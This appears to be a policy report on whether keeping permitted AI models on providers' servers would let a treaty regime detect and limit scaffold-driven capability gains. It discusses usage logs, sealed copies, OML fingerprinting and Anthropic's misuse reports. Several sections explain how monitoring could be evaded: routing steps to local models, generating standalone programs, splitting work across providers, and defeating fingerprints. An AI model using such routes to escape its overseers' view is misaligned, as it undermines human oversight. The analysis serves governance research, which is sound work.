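# Hosted access versus released weights as a way to oversee what is built around permitted AI models

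## Weights, hosted models, scaffolds and the treaty they would fall under

Hosted access and released weights are the two main ways people outside an AI company use its models. Under hosted access, the model stays on servers that the company runs, and customers send requests to it over the internet. When a company releases weights, it publishes the model itself, and anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The difference matters for proposals to limit AI by international agreement, which would stop developers from making some models but leave others in use. People can make a finished model considerably more capable by writing software around it. A company that hosts the model can monitor some of this activity and cut off access, but it cannot do either when the model runs on someone else's machine.

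### Weights and inference

A language model is a long calculation that continues a text. The computer splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns them into numbers, and multiplies and adds those numbers through many layers to produce a probability for each possible next token. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers in this calculation that training sets. A large model has hundreds of billions of them, sometimes trillions. During training, a program compares the model's predictions with real text, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, and repeats this over huge amounts of text. Later rounds of training, for instance on worked examples, adjust the same weights further. Developers measure the computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication.

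Inference means running a trained model. The computer loads the weights into its chips' memory, reads a text, computes one token, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The weights do not change during this process. They are files, so anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model.

With a hosted model, the customer never gets the model's weights. The provider, the organisation that runs the model, offers an app for people and an application programming interface (API) through which a customer's software can send requests and get answers. Every request passes through the provider's machines, where the provider can record it, refuse it or close the account behind it. An open-weight model is one whose weights are public, so users can run it on their own hardware and train it further. Many people still use open-weight models through a hosting company because the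 hardware is expensive. That company sees its customers' requests as any provider does, but a customer who dislikes this can move to another host or to a private machine.

### A scaffold at work

A model on its own only turns text into more text, so it cannot open a file or start a program. A scaffold, which engineers often call a "harness", is the software that calls the model repeatedly and connects it to tools that can do these things. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists instructions, tools, memory and rules for checking results among the parts of a harness, none of which alters the model's weights.

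Suppose a customer has a small program that adds up invoices, and one of its tests fails. She starts a coding scaffold that runs on her laptop and calls a hosted model, and she asks it to fix the problem.

| Step | What happens | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The scaffold sends the task, general instructions and a list of three tools: read a file, change a file, run the tests | Customer's laptop |
| 2 | The model produces a short text in an agreed format, which amounts to a request to run the tests | Provider's servers |
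| 3 | The scaffold recognises the request, runs the tests, and adds the error message to the text so far | Customer's laptop |
| 4 | From the longer text, the model produces a request to read the file that the error message names | Provider's servers |
| 5 | The scaffold reads the file and sends its contents along with everything before | Customer's laptop |
| 6 | The model produces a corrected line and a request to put it in the file | Provider's servers |
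| 7 | The scaffold changes the file and reports that it has done so | Customer's laptop |

The loop repeats to rerun the tests. They pass, the model produces a closing message with no tool request, and the scaffold stops. In this simple design, the model retains nothing between requests, so the scaffold sends the accumulated text each time. The provider therefore receives whatever the scaffold puts into its requests, but not the scaffold's code or the files that stay on the laptop. If the customer ran an open-weight model on her own hardware, every step in the table would take place there.

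Larger scaffolds work on the same principle. They may split a job among several copies of the model, have one copy check another's work, or keep notes that last for days.

### Gains that no training run produces

A rule on training counts the operations used to change a model's weights. Writing a better scaffold adds nothing to that count because it leaves the weights unchanged. It also does not require a large cluster of chips. Yet with the new scaffold, the model may complete tasks it used to fail. The improvement due to the scaffold alone is called the scaffold gain.

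Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a way to express such improvements in training compute, the unit that training rules use. They compare the test scores of a model trained with compute C, with and without the improvement. They then estimate C′, the training compute that a model of the same family would need to reach the higher score without the improvement. The ratio C′/C is the compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 5 means that the improvement raised that score as much as using five times the training compute would have.

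The survey of techniques from the preceding years put most gains above 5 and some above 20. These figures cover fine-tuning as well as scaffolds. Fine-tuning is a short extra round of training that changes the weights, typically for less than 1% of the original training cost. The survey has only one firm estimate for scaffolds themselves, which is for Language Agent Tree Search (LATS). This scaffold tries several next steps, tests them, and follows the promising branches. On a set of short programming problems, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with LATS beat the newer GPT-4 prompted with a few examples. GPT-4 had taken roughly ten times as much compute to train, so the gain was above 10. However, LATS used about 80 times the usual computation per problem at inference, because it generated five candidates at each of eight levels and called the model twice per candidate.

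These numbers are now out of date, and they were rough when published. Davidson and colleagues estimated them from other people's published results and ran no experiments of their own. They also pointed out that the ratio is not meaningful for many agents, because a bare model cannot browse the web or execute code, however much training it has had.

Recent work mostly reports plain before-and-after scores. Zhang and colleagues had models improve their own scaffolds by proposing small edits in response to recurring failures. With its weights unchanged, the model GLM-5 rose from 42.9% to 57.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, when tested on tasks whose transcripts it never saw while proposing edits. The gain is probably somewhat inflated, since the starting scaffold was minimal and the procedure kept only edits that did not lower the score on those same tasks. A scaffold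 developed with one model can also improve another. *StarHarness* (2026) reports that a scaffold developed with GPT-5.4 raised GPT-5.5's score on the benchmark ITBench from 50.8% to 78.7% without any changes to the scaffold.

Studies disagree about how much scaffolding can still improve the strongest models. In *Task-CoEvolve* (2026), a search through ten candidate scaffolds for DeepSeek-V4-Flash never beat the starting score of 70.8%, which the paper attributes to stronger models needing less scaffolding. A survey, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), reports that scores for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, with a spread of only about four points for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) likewise found that for open-weight models on their coding tasks, the choice of scaffold affected cost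 more than accuracy. The StarHarness results partly agree, since GPT-5.5 gained the least of the models on each of the three benchmarks, but it still gained between 10.7 and 27.9 points.

Part of this pattern comes from the tests. A model that already solves nearly every task in a set has little room to improve, so the set cannot show how much a scaffold would add on harder tasks. This does not explain the DeepSeek result, where three in ten tasks remained unsolved, but one search with ten candidates is weak evidence for a general rule. It seems safest to treat scaffold gain as real, uneven, and hard to predict for a given model and task.

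Some of the gain from scaffolds may come from extra computation at inference. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) found that scaffolds which scored higher on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 also used more computation, but it did not establish that the computation caused the improvement. Developers also cannot always train the benefit into the weights. In the experiments in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), models trained to imitate a scaffolded model of the same size performed worse than it did, although larger models could narrow or close the gap.

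### The draft agreement

No treaty limiting AI training exists. The most detailed public draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a likely cause of human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with a technical body to carry out the rules. They acknowledge that the political will for it is lacking. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, has the same limits. So does *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the book companion site If Anyone Builds It, but it proposes a different governing body.

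The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need advance approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and may use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. Models that predate the agreement may receive at most 10²³ FLOP of further training. The technical body can authorise exceptions, for example for medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

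Limits on chips back up the limits on training. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be kept in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a permitted private cluster could do small training runs, but a prohibited run would be impractical. The draft does not prohibit running a finished model on such a cluster.

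A scaffold falls far below these compute thresholds, and so do the lighter kinds of fine-tuning. Davidson and colleagues estimated that teaching one model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a thousandth of the amount at which monitoring begins.

Scher and colleagues deliberately focus their framework on preventing training, and write that "controls on inference would require more invasive measures". Inspections of monitored facilities serve mainly to tell permitted inference from prohibited training, for instance by limiting the bandwidth between chips, which training needs far more of. MIRI's summary describes the purpose of the inspections more broadly and includes prohibited research. In their notes, Scher and colleagues concede that checking whether an existing model is doing something dangerous is much harder than checking whether someone is making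 a new one, and they leave open how hard. They thought the lighter approach was sufficient because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much through inference alone. If a model could do that, they argue, controls would have to extend to inference.

The assumption behind the lighter controls is becoming outdated because it was based on much weaker models. By October 2026, the best system that Dan and colleagues tested solved 99.4% of the 642 software tasks in their benchmark, although repairing software is a narrower skill than AI research.

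No article in the draft forbids releasing weights. According to the notes, people will go on using models that are already public, including some above the draft's training threshold, and the aim is only to prevent large modifications to them. As one preparatory step, the authors suggest that the United States and China agree on standards for open-weight models in connection with biological and similar weapons. As an optional sanction, the coalition could bar countries outside the agreement from using hosted AI models through APIs.

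The draft is unclear about whether it restricts scaffolds, which no article names. Its definition of a training run covers processes that optimise a model's parameters, and its definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes those that do not change the parameters, such as prompting. The article on restricted research likewise lists improvements to training methods. In the notes to that article, however, Scher and colleagues want the ban to cover all research that might increase AI capabilities, and they mention inference algorithms. A general search procedure like LATS could fit that description. The invoice-repairing agent above would more likely count as application-specific work, which the draft encourages.

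Scher and colleagues come closest to addressing this problem in their notes on testing, where they foresee that someone might discover a prompting method that makes an old model perform much better, and they want the technical body to follow such progress. The testing article provides for tests on models from declared training runs, so a model that predates the agreement would escape testing unless somebody trained it further in such a run. No provision gives the technical body a way to learn which scaffolds customers have built. The body's head could change the boundary of restricted research immediately, and the change could stand for thirty days before the governing council had to approve it. But enforcing a new boundary against scaffolds would still require finding them, and counting chips and training operations would not reveal them.

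Davidson and colleagues suggested in 2023 that developers could examine the inputs and outputs of their APIs, and restrict functions or the frequency of use when an enhancement looked risky. The idea is related to what governance researchers call structured access, and it assumes that the model is hosted. If an agreement required permitted models to stay on their providers' servers, could its enforcers detect capability gains from scaffolds as they happened, and limit them?

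## The argument for keeping permitted models hosted

The idea of controlling a model by keeping it on a server is older than coding agents. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, pointed out that a model is both a file, which people can copy and alter, and a tool, which they can use without having the file. Shevlane used the term "structured access" for hosting a model so that people can use it while the developer keeps the file. Once a developer releases the file, it cannot be taken back. An early example of structured access was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved customers could use only through a web page or an API.

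Shevlane distinguished controls built into the software from rules that a provider enforces on its users. To keep a model from giving medical diagnoses, a developer could leave medical texts out of its training data, which is a software-level control, or vet customers and turn away anyone who wants a diagnosis tool, which is a procedural control. A user with a local copy can undo software-level controls by retraining the model. Procedural controls work best when the model runs on a server, where the provider can enforce and change its rules. Shevlane wrote that structured access is "an uphill struggle" when the model runs on users' own hardware.

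One of Shevlane's examples is close to the problem of scaffolds. OpenAI did not want outside developers to build open-ended chatbots on GPT-3, but its documentation suggested that it would accept one that answered only mathematics questions. A developer could build one by inserting each user's question into a template of sample questions and answers. In Shevlane's version, one sample asks about the 1996 American presidential election, and the sample answer is a refusal. The developer sends the whole template to the provider with every question, so the provider "in theory could notice" if the developer removed the refusal or added samples on other subjects.

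This is a modest claim. Anyone who reads the template can see that the chatbot in the example becomes broader. A scaffold, however, may make a model much better at a task the provider has already approved. Shevlane wanted to prevent harmful uses, and he expected developers to set the rules, possibly under standards from governments or civil society. He did not discuss treaties or agents that call a model hundreds of times and act on the answers, nor did he suggest that a provider could measure capability from its records.

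### Six premises

The regime (the assumed international agreement and its enforcement body) would need much more from hosted access than Shevlane claimed it offers. The argument that hosting would let the regime see and restrict gains from scaffolds depends on six premises.

1. Every step of a scaffold must call the hosted model. If some steps run without it, the provider's records have gaps, and a cap on calls does not cap the work.
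2. Records of the calls show what the customer is building. If they do not, the provider can still ration everyone's use, but it cannot pick out the scaffolds that matter.
3. The provider can restrict what it sees. If it cannot, the regime may learn of a dangerous scaffold and still have to stop the customer by other means, such as the courts.
4. The provider can tie calls to a real customer. If it cannot, one person can spread a project over many accounts, and can return under a new name after a ban.
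5. The provider reports truthfully to the regime and obeys it. If it does not, the regime knows only what the provider chooses to disclose. The provider could also build powerful scaffolds around its own model without telling anyone.
6. No equally capable copy runs elsewhere. If one does, a customer whom the provider turns away can use that copy instead.

The argument depends on some premises more than others. A provider that cannot interpret its records can still impose rate limits, although they are a crude control. But if an equally capable copy is available elsewhere, the other five premises lose most of their value, because the people the regime is most meant to watch can use that copy instead.

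The definition of a scaffold as software that calls a model seems to support Premise 1, but it guarantees only that some steps call one. Engineers have good commercial reasons to reduce the number of those steps, because calls to the strongest models are slow and expensive.

### Programs that run without the model

One way to save model calls is to have the model write a program and then run the program alone. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had Gemini-2.5-Flash write Python programs to play simple text games such as blackjack and the sliding-tile puzzle. The scaffold ran each program and sent its illegal moves and score back to the model, which revised the code. After about 89 rounds on average, the program could play without any calls to a model. Across 16 one-player games, the programs earned an average reward of 0.870 out of 1, against 0.844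 for GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting, which chose every move itself. The programs scored higher than GPT-5.2 in three games, lower in five and the same in eight. Lou and colleagues did not try this with two-player games, because a program that must anticipate an opponent is much harder to write.

The method also works on office tasks, though less well. *AgentOrch* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a simulation to compare two ways of automating 650 business procedures that involve services such as Slack and Salesforce. In one, the model chose each action after seeing the result of the last. In the other, it wrote the complete workflow in advance, and the workflow then ran with no further calls to the model. Working step by step was more accurate for every model tested, but it took 23 times as many calls, averaged over three models. The accuracy gap was 40.67 percentage points for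 GPT-3.5 Turbo, 15.12 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.53 for Claude Opus 5, so it has narrowed with newer models, but unevenly.

In both studies, the provider could have recorded all of the program's code as it was written. It would not have known how often the customer later ran the program, or on what data, and it could not have withdrawn the program by closing the customer's account.

A stored program repeats decisions the model made earlier, so it suits tasks that recur in a similar form. When the program does not cover a situation, the customer must call the model again or accept the failure. AI research is probably less repetitive than office procedures and would need more calls, although neither study tested this. A greater worry for the regime is a program that is itself the dangerous result, such as a better training algorithm. A customer who obtained one from the hosted model could keep using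 it without calling the model again.

### Small local models

A scaffold can also send its easy steps to a small model on the customer's own computer and only the hard ones to the hosted model. To estimate how many steps are easy, Paul and Nandy (2026), in *AgentRouter*, ran each step of their agents' tasks on four models of different strength and looked for the cheapest one whose result was within 2% of the strongest model's. Only 14.2% of steps overall, and 26.3% in coding, needed the strongest model. About 64% of steps could go to Llama models, whose weights are public. The strongest model in the test was GPT-4o, which is now far behind the frontier, and small models might be able to handle fewer of the steps in harder tasks.

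Dividing the work among models doesn't have to reduce its quality. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer, to decide when to call stronger models and other tools. On a benchmark of tasks that require calling functions, it used GPT-5 in about 40% of steps and beat an agent that used GPT-5 in every step. It could also send some of the remaining steps to GPT-5-mini, which OpenAI hosts too, so OpenAI could have seen more than 40% of the steps.

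Younesi (2026), in *Do I Need the Cloud?*, tested a scaffold that lets a small model propose each action, estimates the chance that the action is wrong, and passes doubtful steps to a stronger model. The stronger model receives a summary of the situation and the tool results needed for that step, but not the full history. On 100 simulated calendar, email and file tasks, the small model alone succeeded in 48%. With 30% of actions passed on, success rose to 69%, compared with 82% when the stronger model did everything. The method did not clearly beat passing on steps at random, which reached 60%. The stronger "cloud" model had only 7 billion parameters, so the test provides little evidence about the strongest hosted models, but it does show that their providers would receive only a minority of the steps from such a scaffold, with much of the context missing.

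Premise 1 is therefore false as stated. A weaker version is still true: a scaffold must call the hosted model whenever it needs a new judgement that the customer cannot get elsewhere. This weakens monitoring more than it weakens restriction. The provider had seen fewer than a third of the actions of Younesi's scaffold, but the scaffold would still fall back to 48% if the provider cut it off. The threat of being cut off matters less as local models improve. In a separate test of single steps, Younesi found that a somewhat larger local model succeeded in 88.5% of cases without help, compared with 92.3% for the stronger model. Premise 1 thus partly depends on premise 6, because good local models take over steps that would otherwise go to the provider.

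### Degrees of access

Providers can offer several forms of access between complete secrecy and free download. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) sorted the releases of 2018 to 2022 into six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable, and fully open, where the training data and code are also public. Solaiman used "hosted access" only for simple interfaces such as ChatGPT's, not for APIs.

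Two other forms of access matter for the regime: agents that run wholly on the provider's servers, and sealed copies, which run at a customer's site but whose weights the customer cannot read. The table compares six forms of access on the first four premises of the argument.

| Access | Do all steps reach the provider? | Do records show the scaffold? | Can the provider restrict use? | Can it identify the customer? |
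|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | Only what the user types or pastes in | Poorly, since other software stays out of sight | Yes | Through the account |
| API | Calls to the model do, but stored programs and local steps do not | In part | Yes | The direct customer, though not always the people behind it |
| Fine-tuning through an API | As with an API | In part, and the training examples too | Yes, and the altered weights stay on the server | As with an API |
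| Agent on the provider's servers | Yes, until the customer takes a program elsewhere | Best of all, since code, files and tool results are there too | Yes, including the tools | As with an API |
| Sealed copy on the customer's hardware | No, unless the machine sends records back | No, with the same exception | Only through limits built into the sealed software | The buyer, but not each user |
| Downloaded weights | No | No | No | No |

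The last two premises depend less on the form of access. A provider may be honest or dishonest under any form of access, but it has nothing to report about a model it does not run. Any hosted model may have an equally capable rival elsewhere, but publishing its weights guarantees that equally capable copies can run outside the provider's control.

The rows do not form a steady progression from more control to less. An agent on the provider's servers can do more for the customer than a bare API, but the provider can also see more of what it does. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, warned that a single spectrum of openness can mislead in this way. They preferred to ask which part of a model a developer shares, with whom, and what those people may do with it. They also suggested fine-tuning through an API as a way to support more uses while keeping the decision to grant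 access reversible. This also helps the regime, because the provider can count the training operations, which the draft agreement limits. But fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, so the provider would have to check what customers train it to do.

Releasing a model's weights does not make it usable by everyone. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argued in *Beyond Release* that access also depends on resources, on the skill and software needed to run a model, and on how useful it is to a given group, for instance whether it works well in their language. Running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, takes at least eight Nvidia H100 chips at reduced precision, and twelve at its original precision with the longest inputs. The chips cost $200,000 to $300,000. Most individuals could not afford that, but many companies could. The draft agreement requires monitoring above 16 chips,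 so a company could run such a model privately without breaking the draft's rules. Smaller models are much cheaper to run, and some run on a personal computer.

### Sealed local copies and OML

Sealed copies rely on confidential computing, hardware features that keep data and weights encrypted while a machine uses them. The machine's operator can run the model but cannot read or alter it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that, with suitable settings, a protected model can run almost as fast as an unprotected one on Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

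Such copies are already on sale. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* describes Gemini models on Google-managed hardware that connects to the customer's own network. The company also offers an "air-gapped" version with no outside connection. Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* advertises the product as usable "without limits, tracking or surprise costs". Dell was describing a price that does not depend on use, but regulators would want both limits and tracking. They could require the sealed software to keep logs and stop after a set number of requests. At an air-gapped site, inspectors would have to collect the logs in person.

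According to *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the American military uses OpenAI's models only through the cloud, where OpenAI runs its own safety checks and can "independently verify" that nobody crosses agreed limits.

A more ambitious scheme would let anyone download a model but require the owner's permission for each use. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024), short for open-access, monetizable and loyal, formally defined this goal. Before running an input x, the user sends the owner h(x), a code derived from x. If the owner approves, it returns a token that works only for that input. The downloaded model should answer almost exactly as the original would with the token, and poorly without it. The owner could use the tokens to count and refuse requests, which would help with premise 3. But h(x) can conceal the input, so the owner need not learn anything about the scaffold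 from these requests.

It is difficult to make the permission check permanent. If it is a separate piece of code, a user who has the whole file can find it and delete it, so the check has to be part of the calculation that produces good answers. Cheng and colleagues proved that no scheme is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited permitted queries. Even permitted answers help an attacker, who can train a copy on them. To prevent a copy with an average squared error of at most ε, the owner must keep the number of permitted answers, N, below a limit of the form

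N < c·(d + log(1/δ))/ε²

where d measures the complexity of the model, δ is the accepted chance that the copying attempt misses that accuracy, and c is a constant. The less accurate the copy an attacker will settle for, the fewer answers the owner can safely give.

None of the methods Cheng and colleagues reviewed gives a full solution. Scrambling the code causes almost no slowdown but offers no guarantee against a determined attacker. Computing on encrypted data is provably secure, but often 1,000 to 100,000 times slower. Protected hardware was the most promising, but they considered it unavailable for large models because the necessary graphics chips were not on the market. The Blackwell results and Google's products have since made that judgement out of date. They show that the hardware can protect the weights, but not that it can require permission for each use.

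OML 1.0, the version that Cheng and colleagues built, detects violations after they happen. Its developers train secret question-and-answer pairs, called fingerprints, into the model. Companies that host the model put down a deposit and promise to obtain permission for every use. Inspectors then send the secret questions to public services, and if a service gives the secret answer without a matching permission, the company running it loses its deposit. If a company fails to obtain permission for a share α of its requests, the probability that n secret questions all fail to catch it is (1 − α)ⁿ. When that share is a tenth, 50 questions reduce the probability to about 0.5%.

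Fingerprinting could work against a business that sells access to the public. It can't catch someone who runs the model privately, because inspectors have no service to query. Hostile companies may also be able to evade it. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) attacked ten recent fingerprinting schemes in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, a study that shares several authors with OML. They completely bypassed the ownership check in all ten, while the models remained useful to customers.

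## What usage logs reveal about a scaffold, and what they miss

Premise 2 of the argument is that records of a customer's calls show what the customer is building. A usage log holds the text of each request and answer, the time, the account and the number of input and output tokens. For an agent, most of the useful evidence is in the requests, which contain the scaffold's instructions, tool list and tool results.

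### A night of requests

Suppose an analyst looks at one night of activity on a small software company's API account. All the entries in this table are invented.

| Field | Entry | What the analyst could infer | What stays unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| System instructions | Some requests tell the model to plan, some to write code, some to review it. The wording changes every 40 minutes | The scaffold gives copies of the model different jobs, and someone is revising it | Whether a person or a program makes the revisions |
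| Tool definitions | Read a file, edit a file, run tests, start a worker, save a note | The agent can change code, start helpers and keep a memory | What the programs behind these names do |
| Tool results | Parts of a program that multiplies matrices; "38 of 50 tests passed" | The subject of the work, and whether a step succeeded | Anything the scaffold cut before sending |
| Timing | Each request follows the last answer within half a second, all night, apart from regular 11-minute pauses | Software drives the loop | What happens during the pauses |
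| Token counts | Typically 60,000 in and 400 out; the input sometimes drops from 150,000 to 20,000 | The agent reads a lot and writes short commands, and the scaffold shortens its history | How the scaffold decides what to keep |
| Parallel sessions | 24 at once, repeating the same 50 tasks after each change of wording | Someone is comparing versions of the scaffold | How they score the versions |

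The analyst could draw a fair outline of this scaffold but would find it harder to say what it is for. Matrix multiplication takes up most of the computation in training a neural network, but video games and engineering software need it too.

Investigators have used timing and token counts in a similar way. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the company investigated a hacking group that was using its Claude models and that it linked to the Chinese state. Each task looked legitimate on its own, but at its peak the group's software sent several requests per second, too many for a person to type. Claude also took in far more text than it produced, which suggested that it was analysing data and not writing explanations for someone to read. From this evidence Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

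Patterns like these can show that an agent is running, but an analyst needs the text to learn what it is doing. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of agent logging, treats timestamps, operation identifiers and status codes as insufficient unless the log also contains the corresponding inputs and results. A provider that deletes the text and keeps only the billing data would therefore lose the information in the first three rows of the table.

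The table also depends on the analyst knowing which requests belong together. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no reliable way to group separate API requests into sessions of agent activity, so its researchers studied 998,481 tool requests one at a time. Matching repeated text should help in simple cases, since a basic scaffold resends the whole history with each call. It would work less well for a scaffold that shortens its history or starts each worker with an empty one.

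### What stays on the customer's side

The code that connects the requests runs on the customer's machine. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) automates the kind of search in the invented log, and its design shows how the evidence can end up in different places. A coding agent opens a folder of earlier scaffolds, their scores and transcripts of their runs. It works out why they failed and writes a new scaffold. Other software tests the new scaffold and saves the results in the same folder. A typical run tries about 60 scaffolds over 20 rounds. A single test can produce up to 10 million tokens of records, and the agent reads only some of them. In the most demanding setting, it read a median of 82 files per round.

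Anthropic's Claude Code wrote the scaffolds, so its requests to Anthropic would have contained the new code and any scores it had read. But in the text-classification experiments, the scaffolds were for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, so Anthropic's logs would not have covered those test runs. The logs would also have lacked the final scores, because Lee and colleagues hid the results on the held-out test tasks from the agent.

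*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) divides the work similarly. One model is told to build a scaffold that raises another model's benchmark scores, and to stop when performance levels off. The first model's provider could easily see this purpose in its logs, while the second's would see only test questions in changing formats. If a person designed the scaffold without a model's help, there would be no log of the design work.

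Such searches can also be short. In *MemoHarness* (2026), ten rounds of search raised a scaffold's success rate on a set of financial tasks from 60.0% to 76.7%. *HarnessFlow* (2026), a more recent method, improved average test scores across six benchmarks by 10.89 percentage points over a basic scaffold. It needs an automatic grader, so it has to run scaffolds on tasks with checkable answers. These runs should leave a repetitive pattern in the tested model's log, but the grader can run anywhere.

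Human work leaves even less evidence. In the autonomy study, Anthropic noted that a person may later check the work of an agent that seems to act alone, and the provider wouldn't see it. The provider also often can't tell whether an action was real. Anthropic couldn't determine whether financial trades that Claude ordered took place, and it thought many apparent data thefts were security tests.

Usage logs could miss the steps that matter most for scaffold gain, such as an engineer's idea for a better memory system or the comparison that shows it works. A provider might see the new memory system in use without knowing whether it improved the agent.

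### Agents on the provider's servers

A provider sees more when it also supplies the scaffold. Claude Code normally runs on the customer's machine, but because it is Anthropic's own product, the company can link its requests and follow a piece of work from start to finish. Anthropic could therefore measure how long the agent worked before stopping, which it could not have done from its API traffic. At the 99.9th percentile, that time grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

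An agent that runs wholly on the provider's servers can leave an even fuller record. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends keeping the inputs and outputs of every component, including the filters and the code that interprets the model's answers. An investigator could then work out which part of the scaffold contributed to an outcome. For an ordinary API customer, the provider has only the model's inputs and outputs.

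However, hosting an agent does not guarantee a usable record. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) examined Agentverse, a platform that hosts other people's agents, and found that its logs covered only a recent window of time. Developers could not run structured searches of the logs or trace a task's path through the system, and the platform had no alerts for unusual behaviour. The regime would have to specify what providers must record. Even then, a hosted agent could send part of its work to a computer elsewhere.

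Agent identifiers could fill some of the gaps. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes labels that link the activity of helper agents to the agent that created them, which ordinary login tokens cannot do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a lasting identifier for each copy of an agent and a record of every message between agents. With such labels, the analyst would know which of the 24 parallel sessions in the invented log belonged to the same job.

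Customers have their own reasons to label each helper agent with an identifier for its project, since the labels help them find faults. But the provider would have to rely on the customer's scaffold, which creates the helpers, to label them honestly. Although a provider could refuse requests without an identifier, it could not tell from the identifiers alone whether two agents with different labels were working on the same project.

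### Workflows that investigators recognised

The best public evidence on what provider logs can show is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which describes cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one espionage operation, investigators recognised groups of agents in which a lead agent split the work among many helpers running in parallel. The operators also saved their instructions and progress between sessions so that later agents could continue where earlier ones had stopped. In a weapons case, the users had one copy of Claude write code, a second do research and a third review the first one's work.

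Anthropic also traced how scaffolds spread. Its November 2025 report on the Chinese group described a way of running largely autonomous attacks. By September 2026, Anthropic had found operators ranging from state services to lone individuals using similar methods, and publicly available agent frameworks reproduced much of the same scaffolding. These findings are encouraging for premise 2 because investigators could recognise a type of scaffold, not just a single forbidden request, and follow it from one group to another over ten months. A public framework may be easier to recognise than a private one, because an analyst can download it and compare its standard instructions with those in the logs.

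Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to help build training environments and to work on the design of new models, alongside a much larger effort to train its own models on Claude's answers. So a provider can sometimes tell that a customer is doing AI research, which is the kind of use that would be most important to detect under the regime. But the whole operation involved up to nearly 3 million exchanges a day, and a team trying out a new scaffold would need far fewer.

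These are also only the cases that Anthropic found, and nobody knows how many it missed. Many involved victims, weapons or stolen data, which helped investigators recognise the purpose of the work, but building a better scaffold for AI research involves none of these.

Anthropic separately analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that orchestration, the way users organise agents to do the work, now distinguishes high-risk from low-risk users better than technical skill does. This is a reason to monitor scaffolds, but the analysis covered only banned accounts, so it cannot show how well orchestration distinguishes them from the many legitimate businesses that also run teams of agents.

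### A scheme divided among several providers

Another case in the September report shows how little of an operation may be visible in a single exchange. A studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 artificial personas talking with at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote the personas' messages, which numbered about 2.36 million. A smaller model from another company suggested replies for hired workers, who appeared in the apps alongside the personas, and a third model edited the profile pictures.

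The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. According to Anthropic, no exchange revealed the deception or how the apps made money. A provider reading one conversation would have seen a character chatting with a user, but would not have known that the user thought the character was a real person. The makers of the other models would have had even less information.

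Anthropic uncovered the scheme anyway. The studio had also used Claude to build the apps, and the investigators had seen documentation from that work. They probably learned more from it than from the chats. They shared their findings with the other providers. Such cooperation could help the regime, which might require all providers to let a single body compare their records. That comparison would not cover models that customers run themselves. In another case, a user developing military software with Claude connected it to a self-hosted model on an internal network, and no provider would have had a log of what that model did.

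A scaffold builder could split a project the same way just to save money, without meaning to hide anything. Each provider would see a modest piece of software, and none would see how well the pieces worked together.

### Scaffold growth or ordinary software work?

After recognising a scaffold, the regime would still need to tell a prohibited improvement from the everyday work of software companies. That work is common, and software engineering accounted for nearly half of all tool requests in Anthropic's sample. The table lists five signs that an analyst might look for, each with an innocent case that fits it equally well.

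| Sign in the log | Why it might matter | A benign case |
|---|---|---|
| The same tasks recur with changed instructions | Someone may be searching for a better scaffold | A shop tests its customer-service agent before each update |
| Many helpers work in parallel | The scaffold can take on larger projects | A bank converts thousands of old programs to a new language |
| Agents run for days and keep notes | The scaffold can pursue long tasks without people | A publisher checks its whole archive for broken links |
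| The model writes or revises scaffold code | The system may be improving itself | A firm that sells agents fixes bugs in its product |
| The tasks involve training or evaluating AI models | The work may speed up prohibited research | A hospital trains a small model to read scans |

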